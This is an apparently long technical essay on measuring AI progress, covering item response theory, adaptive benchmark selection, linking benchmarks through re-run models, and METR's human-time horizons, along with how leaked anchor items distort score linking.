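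The ability scale also showed progress for longer. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while the ability estimate from 500 chosen items kept rising. Over the whole run, monotonicity was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for ability.

Selection also reduced the noise from faulty questions. Hofmann and colleagues counted the mislabelled items in each 100-item test, using MMLU questions that other researchers had checked for errors. Tests averaged 0.75 mislabelled items with random selection and 0.01 with Fluid Benchmarking. An item with a wrong answer key usually has low discrimination, so the rule doesn't select it. The rule would also skip a sound question that tests a skill unrelated to the rest of the benchmark, because success on it doesn't rise with overall ability either.

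### The dispute over variance

A year earlier, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote of the "false promise" of item response theory for language models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights, and measured the spread of their scores. They then repeated the measurement with tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that uses item response theory to choose 100 representative items and gives the same items to every model. The spread was much larger, with the standard deviation on HellaSwag rising from 0.21 points to 2.06.

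However, a test of 100 items is noisier than a test of 10,000 however one chooses them. If differences between seeds are independent from item to item, the spread should grow with the square root of the reduction in items. The last column shows what this predicts:

| Benchmark | Items in full | Spread, full benchmark | Spread, 100 tinyBenchmarks items | Spread predicted for any 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
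| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 2.7 |

The shorter test could therefore explain the whole increase, so these figures aren't evidence that item response theory did any harm. Hofmann and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with equal numbers of items, and still found tinyBenchmarks noisier. Its total variation was 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items and 6.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. They conclude that the problem is giving every model the same items, not item response theory itself.

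This seems right for a single training run, which is what they measured. They didn't repeat the test with different seeds, and a developer comparing two training recipes also needs to know how much results vary between seeds. Ability estimates can be noisier than accuracy when items are chosen at random. On 100 random HellaSwag items, total variation was 3.8 for accuracy and 12.0 for ability, and the figure for ability fell to 2.0 only with adaptive selection.

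Madaan and colleagues had a second objection, which Fluid Benchmarking doesn't answer. They set aside the best 14 of 70 models and found that the items that separated the weaker models often didn't separate these 14. Some of those items were now too easy, while some items that every weaker model failed were informative about the strong ones. Agreement was better when they split the models at random. This shows that results from weak models are a poor guide to which items will matter for strong ones. It doesn't prove that the parameter a differs between weak and strong models, because their measure of discrimination was the correlation between success on an item and the overall score, which is zero whenever all the models fail.

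### ATLAS

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* presents ATLAS, a similar system for finished models. Its developers calibrated each of five benchmarks on between about 3,500 and 4,700 models, though many of these are probably close relatives of one another. Fluid Benchmarking used 102. ATLAS uses the three-parameter model, which allows for lucky guesses, and this makes an item less informative. With a = 1.5 and a minimum chance of success of 25%, an item whose difficulty equals the policy's ability gives 0.34 units of information, compared with 0.56 if guessing is ignored.

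ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items, so that the same few questions don't turn up in every test. On average, two models shared between 11% and 24% of their items. ATLAS stops when the standard error falls to a target, after at least 30 and at most 500 items. With the strictest target, 0.1, it used between 41 and 89 items on average. The table compares its errors with those from 100 random items. Errors in ability are relative to an estimate from the whole bank, and errors in accuracy are relative to the score on the whole bank.

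| Benchmark (items in bank) | Items used | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (5,600) | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA (627) | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| WinoGrande (1,045) | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| GSM8K (1,306) | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
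| ARC (839) | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

ATLAS estimates a model's accuracy from an adaptive test by combining the observed results on the attempted items with the model's predicted chances of success on all the others. Its ability estimates were clearly more accurate than those from 100 random items on three benchmarks, but its accuracy estimates were only about as good on most benchmarks and were worse on GSM8K. The paper reports a saving of up to 90% relative to the full benchmark, and a developer who wants only a percentage could get much of that saving by sampling 100 items at random.

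The errors are also larger than the stopping rule implies. A standard error of 0.1 corresponds to an average absolute error of about 0.08, but the average error on HellaSwag was nearly twice that. Most of that excess came from using different estimation methods for the adaptive test and the whole bank. With the same method for both, the error on HellaSwag fell to 0.087. It stayed near 0.14 on WinoGrande and GSM8K, so the calculated standard errors are probably too small for those two benchmarks.

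Adaptive selection saves little when the bank is small. The developers also tested ATLAS on single MMLU subjects. In college chemistry, which has 77 usable questions, the strictest target required all of them, and a target of 0.3 required about 18. Many agent benchmarks are about this size.

### Tests on safety benchmarks and agents

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking's adaptive selection to six safety benchmarks, where a "correct" answer is a safe one. In each trial they held out ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and compared how the ten ranked on a small test with how they ranked on the full benchmark. The table gives the rank correlations.

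| Benchmark | Calibration models | Items in full | Items used | Fluid Benchmarking | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 72 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 67 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 67 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 19 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 67 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 19 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

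The savings on the first three are large, although a ranking of ten models is a coarse test. Selection didn't help on HarmBench, and it made results worse on SafetyBench once the tests got longer. With 19 items, Fluid Benchmarking reached about 0.71 on SafetyBench, against 0.46 for random selection, but random selection had caught up by 68 items and then pulled ahead. The ability estimates don't explain this, because they also reached 0.97 with random items. The most likely cause is the calibration. Nineteen models are far too few to estimate discriminations for more than 11,000 items, so the rule would have picked many items that only seemed informative. The biology benchmark also had only 19 calibration models and did reasonably well, so the small number of models can't be the whole explanation.

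Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the item parameters describe a particular population of models rather than intrinsic properties of the items. They recommend adaptive selection when cost and an accurate ranking matter most, and a fixed subset when comparability and simplicity matter more. The fixed subsets they built with the same information formula needed somewhat more items than adaptive selection, but still saved at least 80% on the benchmarks where selection helped.

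For agents, where a full evaluation can cost more than $2,000, the best evidence comes from Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*. They used stored results from 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified and 65 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They treated each system in turn as new, removed every system built on the same model family from the calibration data, and tried to predict its full score from a few tasks. With 20 tasks, the average errors were:

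| Tasks and method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks, share solved | 8.2 points | 7.3 points |
| Random tasks, item response model | 4.8 points | 5.2 points |
| Chosen tasks, item response model | 3.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Chosen tasks, share solved | 7.2 points | 13.2 points |

Choosing tasks by Fisher information therefore helps with agents too, even with only about a hundred systems for calibration. With an error of three or four points, though, it still can't separate agents whose scores are close. The last row shows why nobody should report the plain percentage from an adaptive test. On Terminal-Bench, the share of chosen tasks that a system solved was a much worse guide to its full score than the share of random tasks it solved.

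Johnson and Helm also tried using what an agent did during a run, as well as whether it passed or failed. They had a language model summarise each run, and predicted the new system's score from its similarity to earlier systems. On SWE-bench Verified, adding this prediction reduced the error from 12.7 points to 8.1 after a single random task, but made no difference after 20 chosen tasks.

### Policies that outgrow the bank

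These agent results come from systems on the same leaderboards as the calibration systems, so they don't show what happens when a new policy is much stronger than all of them, which is when developers most need a trustworthy measure of progress. ATLAS was partially tested for this on ARC, with items calibrated on models released before May 2024 and then used to test 322 later ones. The average ability error was between 0.126 and 0.162, depending on the stopping target, compared with between 0.084 and 0.117 for a random split of models. The accuracy error rose from just over 3 points to about 4.5. This loss is tolerable, but the later models were probably not far ahead of the earlier ones. Ling and colleagues report that when models improve a lot, methods that rely on past results may lose much of their advantage over random sampling.

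The hardest items in a bank are the least well calibrated. If no calibration model solved an item, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the data equally well. Hofmann and colleagues note that all such items get in effect the same maximum difficulty. A policy stronger than every calibration model is soon given these items, and adaptive selection among them is more or less random. If one policy solves 40% of them and the next solves 70%, the second is better, but the distance between the two on the scale depends on item parameters that nobody has measured. ATLAS avoids assigning arbitrary difficulties by removing every item on which the calibration models hardly differ, but this also removes the items needed to measure a stronger policy.

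The ability estimate also becomes less precise. If the hardest usable items have a = 1.5 and lie two units below the policy's ability, 50 of them give a standard error of 0.44, as in the table of Fisher information, and a better selection rule can't reduce that error.

Hofmann and colleagues therefore call for regular refitting with results from new models, after which maintainers have to link the refitted bank to the old one. The adaptive method of Wang and colleagues delays refitting by keeping all item difficulties fixed while the bank covers the policy's ability. It searches for new items and refits only when the bank doesn't cover that ability.

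Refitting also requires answers that adaptive testing doesn't collect. If each new policy attempts only 50 items near its own ability, most of the bank gets no new results, and maintainers can't tell whether an old easy item has become easier because its answer leaked. They can collect the missing answers by adding a few random items to every test and leaving them out of the ability estimate. Ten extra items for each of 100 policies would give 1,000 new answers, or about one for each item in a bank of 1,000. Those are enough to detect a change across the whole bank, but far too few to recalibrate individual items.

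## Using re-run models or human time as the reference

Anchor items and calibrated banks connect two tests through their tasks. We can also connect them through the test takers, by running an old policy on the new tasks. School examiners can rarely do this, because a pupil who sat last year's paper has had a year of lessons since. A frozen AI system doesn't change, so re-running it can fill in an empty cell of the two-by-two table even if every task is new.

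An old model also can't have memorised tasks written after its training ended, but it may have memorised some of the old ones. If leaked answers raised its results on the old tasks by half a logit, the new tasks would look half a logit too hard, and every new policy would score half a logit too high on the old scale. The measured gain over the re-run policy would still be correct, because both policies faced the new tasks.

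In the one-parameter model, re-running an old policy that solves about half of 100 old tasks and half of 100 new ones places the new form on the old scale with a standard error of 0.28 logits, the same as linking through 100 shared items. Re-running five old policies would reduce the error to about 0.13 if they failed independently, but models from one family tend to fail on the same tasks. A policy that solves almost none of the new tasks helps little, so the best policies to re-run are those that were recently near the frontier.

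### Old opponents and common test takers

Researchers who simulate evolution ran into the same problem in the 1990s. When pursuers and evaders evolve against each other, each population is the other's test. The pursuers might catch half the evaders in both generation 10 and generation 200, although both sides have become far better. In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed saving the best individuals from each generation and testing current individuals against opponents from earlier generations. If pursuers from generation 200 catch nearly all the evaders from generation 10, the pursuers have improved. These tests can also reveal a lost skill, as when a pursuer beats every recent evader but fails against a much older one because recent evaders no longer required that skill.

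ATLAS, the adaptive system described above, uses common test takers for a different purpose: linking subsets of a benchmark. Its developers calibrated large benchmarks in subsets, then put the subsets on one scale by giving every calibration the same average and spread of ability. This is reasonable because the same models answered every subset. Linking is easy here because there are thousands of these models and their answers are already stored.

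### A Lean benchmark that hardens with the agent

Re-running is harder when the policies and the tasks both change every few hours. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The language model stayed the same, but the agent could rewrite its own prompts, tools and working procedure. Each generation added up to three new variants, and the highest scorer became the champion.

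The benchmark had 76 tasks at three levels: simple warm-up lemmas, competition problems from miniF2F, and harder university competition problems from PutnamBench. If the champion solved more than 30% of the tasks, the program retired up to six that every agent in that generation had solved. It replaced each with a task from the next level if the champion had mastered at least 70% of the current level, and otherwise with another task from the same level.

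To keep scores comparable, the program re-ran the champion on the updated benchmark and revised a difficulty coefficient, c. If r_old and r_new are the champion's success rates before and after the update, the rule is

c_new = c_old × r_old / r_new,

with c starting at 1 and r_new counted as at least 10%. Every agent's adjusted score is its success rate times c. The champion of generation 1, for instance, solved 42 of the 76 tasks. The coefficient then rose from 1.00 to 1.11, which fits a re-run that solved 38.

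By generation 13, c had reached 3.17. It stayed there to the end of the run at generation 15, since the champion of generation 13 solved only 29% of the tasks and so did not trigger an update. Li and colleagues also tested selected agents on 244 held-out miniF2F problems that never changed. Multiplying their published success rates by c gives:

| Generation | Agent | Success on its own benchmark | c | Adjusted score | Held-out success |
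|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seed | 36.8% | 1.00 | 37% | 12.7% |
| 2 | c12 | 61.8% | 1.11 | 69% | 38.9% |
| 9 | c52 | 32.9% | 2.07 | 68% | 11.9% |
| 13 | c99 | 29.0% | 3.17 | 92% | 40.6% |
| 15 | c144 | 30.3% | 3.17 | 96% | 45.1% |

Agents c12 and c52 have almost the same adjusted score, but c12 solved more than three times as many held-out problems. The generation 9 agent did no better on those problems than the seed, and the adjusted scores did not show this collapse. Li and colleagues attribute the uneven progress to selection, which rewarded success on the active benchmark and not on the held-out problems.

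A second run kept the original 76 tasks throughout, and its best agent solved 32.0% of the held-out problems. The gap between 45.1% and 32.0% is about three standard errors, so those two agents almost certainly differ. It is much less certain that the changing benchmark caused the difference. There was only one run of each kind, and Li and colleagues tested nine agents from the changing-benchmark run but only two from the fixed-benchmark run, which gave the former more chances at a high result. Agent c12 had also overtaken the best fixed-benchmark agent by generation 2, when the program could have replaced at most 12 of the 76 tasks, so a lucky early mutation would explain that lead just as well.

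### Why multiplying by a ratio distorts the scale

The ratio rule preserves the champion's score by construction. It gives other agents the right score only if the new tasks reduce every agent's success rate by the same factor, which they don't in a logistic model.

Suppose all the tasks become one logit harder and the re-run champion drops from 50% to 26.9%. Then c = 50 / 26.9 = 1.86. The table gives abilities relative to the champion's, the success rates the one-parameter model predicts, and the scores the rule assigns.

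| Agent's ability | Success on old tasks | Success on new tasks | New success × 1.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 22% |
| 0 (champion) | 50.0% | 26.9% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 93% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 136% |

The strongest agent would solve 88.1% of the old tasks, but the rule gives it 136%. The rule also scores agents weaker than the champion too low. An analyst can avoid both errors by converting each agent's score to logits and adding the champion's loss in logits, instead of multiplying. The champion lost 1 logit, so an agent at 73.1%, or 1 logit, moves to 2 logits, which is 88.1%. This method uses the same re-run and never gives a score above 100%, but the logit of an average score is only a rough guide when the tasks vary widely in difficulty.

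A ratio suits the change to the Lean benchmark even less. The retired tasks were ones that every agent had solved, so replacing one with a task that nobody solves lowers every agent's score by exactly one. The right correction is therefore to add a constant. If six such replacements lower the champion's score from 25 to 19, the ratio is 1.32. A better agent that would have solved 40 of the old tasks solves 34 of the new set, and multiplying by the ratio gives it a score of about 45.

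At c = 3.17, any success rate above 31.5% gives an adjusted score of more than 100%. Agent c144 solved 23 tasks, and one more would have put its adjusted score above 100%. Its adjusted score of 96% implies that it would have solved 73 of the original 76 tasks, which seems too high. The original set had 27 warm-up lemmas and 46 miniF2F problems, and if c144 had solved all the lemmas and 45% of the miniF2F problems, as on the held-out set, it would have scored about 63%. Running c144 on the original 76 tasks would have been an easy way to check the adjusted score.

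### Noise, selection and the tasks that stayed

With so few tasks, a single result noticeably changes the coefficient c. Agent c52 solved 25 tasks, and the rise in c from 2.07 to 2.47 is consistent with it solving 21 in the re-run. If it had solved 22, c would have been 2.35, and if it had solved 20, c would have been 2.59. Any error in c carries over to every later score. Li and colleagues set the model to give its most probable output each time, but results still varied on borderline problems.

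Choosing the highest scorer as champion biases c upward. The highest scorer in a group is usually both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to a re-run. Suppose three agents each average 30% over many runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The best of the three will score about 31.7% on average, but only 30% on average when it runs again. The rule would then raise c by almost 6% even if the benchmark had not changed. In the Lean study c rose eleven times, and eleven rises of that size would multiply it by about 1.8. The true noise may have been smaller, but this bias could account for a fair part of the increase to 3.17. The remedy is to run the chosen champion again on both the old and the new benchmark, and to compute the ratio from those results only.

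The rule also leaves most of the available evidence unused. At least 70 of the 76 tasks carried over at each update, and agents from both generations attempted them. A paired comparison on those tasks needs no coefficient. The retained tasks could also serve as anchor items, so that every agent's answers contribute to the link, not just the champion's total. The champion ran twice on the retained tasks, so the number of tasks on which its two runs disagree directly measures the noise.

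### Stitching benchmarks together through many models

A link through many policies depends less on the luck or peculiarities of one. In their benchmark scale, which links 38 benchmarks through 179 models, Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as a single large item:

score = logistic(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, and one that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow one. The program looks for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the observed ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.

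This approach needs no deliberate re-runs, because many developers test their models on several benchmarks anyway. But links to the newest benchmarks are weak because few models score well on them, and Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates those benchmarks' difficulty as a result.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a continually updated version of the scale, takes its zero and its unit from two models instead of from WinoGrande. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so a model with capability C gets

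index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

In the 2025 estimates, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. GPT-4, at 1.60, would therefore get 125, and o3, at 2.51, would get about 147.

Fixing the scores of two models makes the numbers easier to read, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about those models. In the current version of the index, which uses a Bayesian model, Epoch AI holds both at their assigned values, so they have no margin of error. The uncertainty about the distance between them is instead included in the scores of all the other models. Suppose a refit with new data makes the estimated distance between the two 10% larger. A model at 160 whose estimated distance from GPT-5 hasn't changed would then drop to about 159, which would look like a decline although only the unit had changed. The change would be larger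 for models further from the fixed pair.

Linking through models also requires each model to be the same policy on every benchmark, and here it often isn't. Some of the scores that Ho and colleagues collected came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. For the index, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. One model name may therefore stand for a quick policy that uses little compute on an old benchmark and a slower one that uses much more on a new benchmark. If that happens often, the new benchmark will look easier than it is, and models tested mainly on it will be rated too low.

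A capability of 2.65 means nothing outside the scale, so Ho and colleagues related it to how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. They fitted the formula

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

on about 60% of the models for which they had both measures, and checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, against a direct estimate of 2 hours 18 minutes at the time.

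This agreement may be weaker support than it looks. An August 2026 essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that neither the index nor human time has units of equal size, and that the two may share a measurement artefact. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. This objection matters less for ranking models than for claims that progress is speeding up, which depend on equal units.

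### Human completion time as an outside unit

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses human time as its main unit. Its 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

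If t is the human time for a task and h is the policy's horizon, METR models the chance of success as

P(success) = logistic(β (log h − log t)).

This resembles the two-parameter model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the difficulty comes from human times instead of the models' answers, and the slope β belongs to the policy instead of the item. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives a horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). A policy with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if β = 1, but only 7.5 minutes if β = 0.5. A policy with a longer 50% horizon than another may therefore be less reliable on short tasks.

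Because human completion times already supply the task difficulties, METR can fit each policy separately. It can then compare the horizons of two policies that share no tasks, without re-running the older model. This comparison assumes that tasks from different suites that take humans the same time are, on average, equally hard for a given policy.

METR gets most of its times by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but no knowledge of the particular project, so their times are closer to a new contractor's than to those of someone who knows the code. METR estimates the time when it has no reliable human one. Both kinds of time are noisy, and by METR's analysis, 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length and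 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

Even a perfectly measured human time would leave much of a task's difficulty for AI unexplained. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A suite with more of the tasks it always succeeds on would give GPT-5 a longer horizon, even if the human times were the same.

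### METR's change of suite in January 2026

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which took its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had estimates under the old system.

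The estimated doubling time of the horizon for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. At 165 days, the horizon grows by a factor of about 4.6 in a year, and at 131 days by a factor of about 6.9. The 95% ranges, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used the old estimates for those models in both trends.

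The 165- and 131-day figures came from slightly different sets of models, so the comparison is clearer with models that appear in both. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes on the old suite to 3.5 on the new one, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 26 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 61 times on the new one. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, so these ratios correspond to doubling times of about 188 and 148 days. Both models were frozen, so the change must come from the tasks, the infrastructure or chance rather than progress in AI.

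METR could partly separate the tasks from the infrastructure because it ran some models under every combination. Three have all four results. The horizons are in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither change made any difference. For o3, the horizon rose by 27% in total. Changing the tasks first raises it by 23%, and changing the infrastructure then raises it by another 3%. Changing the infrastructure first lowers it by 17%, and the new tasks then raise it by 53%. Re-running therefore attributes most of o3's change to the tasks in either order, but it can't give one figure for their share. Some of the disagreement between the orders is probably noise.

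METR concludes that the infrastructure explains a relatively small share of the changes. That seems right for most individual models, but the trend may be more sensitive to it. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was a third shorter with Inspect than with Vivaria, while the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a much later model, fell only from 289 minutes to 270. The ratio between the two horizons therefore grew from 31 to 45 even though the tasks were the same. In paired tests, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, so the difference for GPT-4o is unlikely to be only chance. Two models are too few to estimate how much this shortened the doubling time.

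METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. If so, human time didn't fully equate the two suites. Each doubling time describes progress on a particular collection of tasks, so neither is the correct one.

Old policies can also be hard to keep running. Some of the 19 models that METR didn't re-estimate were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed substantial changes to their harness. METR had tested one version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before the developer withdrew those models, but only with the old infrastructure. A maintainer who wants to link through old policies should choose some with downloadable weights, and run hosted models on new tasks before the models are withdrawn.

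### How well human time holds up as a unit

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by that factor too and the ratios between models stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

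The doubling time is less reliable if the error depends on task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and METR would have underestimated recent models' horizons the most.

A related problem is that, even when human times are accurate, difficulty for AI may not rise steadily with them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Elsewhere it was close to a straight line in the logarithm of time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from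 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A model that crosses the flat stretch seems to progress rapidly even though its ability has grown only slightly. Fithian's method combines human time with item response theory, so the AI systems' answers can correct the human times where the two disagree.

Near the top of the suite, the horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. In March 2026 METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The original horizon was longer because a few failures on very easy tasks had forced the logistic curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the same model's horizon dropped to just over 7 hours.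 Most of that drop came from a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well.

### Longer tasks and the latest suite

The revised suite could measure the best models for only a few months. It was nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published a new set of evaluations on 20 November 2026. In their account of it, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one open-ended task, models had to design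 new evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

Human time is a weaker reference for long tasks because few people complete them under timed conditions. In the January suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured time, and the rest had estimates. If a suite had 50 month-long tasks of 160 working hours each, timing three people on every task would take 24,000 hours, which is more than 12 years of full-time work for one person, and some of the attempts would fail. Estimates take much less work, but if they were consistently too high for long tasks, they would lengthen the horizons of the newest models and make progress look faster than it is.

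Re-running models helps check those estimates. If METR runs the same frozen models on the January and November suites, any systematic difference in their horizons must come from the tasks or the conditions, not from progress. The check works best with models that solve some but not all of the tasks in each suite. A model from 2024 will fail nearly all the month-long tasks, and the latest models will solve nearly everything in the January suite, so models released in between are the useful ones.

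## Whether anchor items keep their difficulty

A frozen anchor item can become easier for new policies even though its wording stays the same. Psychometricians call this item parameter drift, which means that a policy today has a different chance of solving the item than an equally able policy had a year ago. In AI, the obvious cause is training data that contains the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. Anchor links and calibrated banks both assume that such drift is small.

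### How leaked anchors distort the link

Suppose that training on leaked answers makes every anchor easier by δ logits for the new policies, while the other items on the new form stay secure. In the one-parameter model, a new policy of ability θ solves an anchor of difficulty b with probability

logistic(θ − (b − δ)) = logistic((θ + δ) − b).

The right-hand side is the chance that a policy of ability θ + δ would have on an unchanged anchor. The link holds the anchor's difficulty at b, so it places the policy at θ + δ. A new item of true difficulty b′ has not leaked, and the policy solves it with probability

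logistic(θ − b′) = logistic((θ + δ) − (b′ + δ)),

so the item appears δ harder than it is. If δ is 0.5, policies that haven't improved at all seem to have gained half a logit, and the maintainers seem to have written harder tasks. As with any shift of the whole scale, the wrong numbers fit the answers exactly as well as the right ones, so more data can't expose the error.

If only some anchors leak, they stand out from the rest. A link that averages the changes in difficulty is off by pδ, where p is the share of anchors that leaked and δ is how much easier each of them became. If five of 20 anchors become one logit easier, the error is 0.25 logits. A link that uses the median change is unaffected by those five. The table shows the error for δ = 1, ignoring noise in the difficulty estimates.

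| Share of anchors leaked | Error with the mean | Error with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once more than half the anchors have leaked, the median is worse than the mean, and the unchanged anchors look like the ones that changed. *Differential Item Functioning* gives an example with five items, of which three are unchanged and two are easier for one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who uses only the 0.8-logit item as an anchor overestimates that group's ability by 0.8 logits, and the three unchanged items seem 0.8 logits harder for it. The median gives the right result, but only because most of the items are unchanged, which the analyst can't confirm from the answers alone.

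If the link includes a stretch, the error also depends on which anchors leak. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and the hardest leaks and appears at 0 in the new calibration, while the others stay where they were. The mean–sigma method then gives a stretch of 1.73 and a shift of 0.58. A policy whose true ability is 2 ends up at about 4.0, although the anchors became only a third of a logit easier on average. The same leak would do less damage in a larger set of anchors.

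Analysts can try to use a statistic to select sound anchors. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested this in a simulation, planting differences between languages in a known fraction of prompts and then selecting 40 anchors. As the fraction grew, more altered prompts were selected because fewer good ones remained, even though the statistic separated the two groups about as well as before. A maintainer who suspects widespread leakage should probably select fewer anchors and accept a less precise link.

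### Leaked answers or a learned skill

Anchors also become easier when policies learn the skill those anchors test. For example, a developer might train a policy on thousands of spreadsheet tasks, none of them in the benchmark, and the spreadsheet anchors would then become easier. This is real progress, and the linked scores should reflect it.

To tell the two apart, we need fresh parallel items, meaning new tasks written to the same specification as the anchors, which no policy can have seen. We also need an old frozen policy that predates the leak, to check whether the fresh items are as hard as the anchors were. Suppose a new policy seems to have gained 1.3 logits on the anchors:

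| | Old policy | New policy, if answers leaked | New policy, if it learned the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 50% | 79% | 79% |
| Fresh parallel items | 50% | 62% | 79% |

In the middle column, the policy's real gain is 0.5 logits and the leak added 0.8. The evidence for the leak is that the policy's scores on anchors and fresh items differ by about 16 points, a gap the old policy doesn't have. With 200 items of each kind, the standard error of this comparison is about 7 points, so the gap would be fairly convincing. With 50 of each, the standard error would be about 13 points, and the gap could easily be chance.

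*CoEval* (2026) shows both effects in one small model, which was trained to memorise 200 public science questions and then tested on those and 100 fresh ones. Before this training, the model scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones. Afterwards, it scored 100% and 74%. The gap grew by about 16 points, which *CoEval* attributes to memorisation. But the score on the fresh questions also rose by 21 points, so the model learned something that carried over to questions it had not seen.

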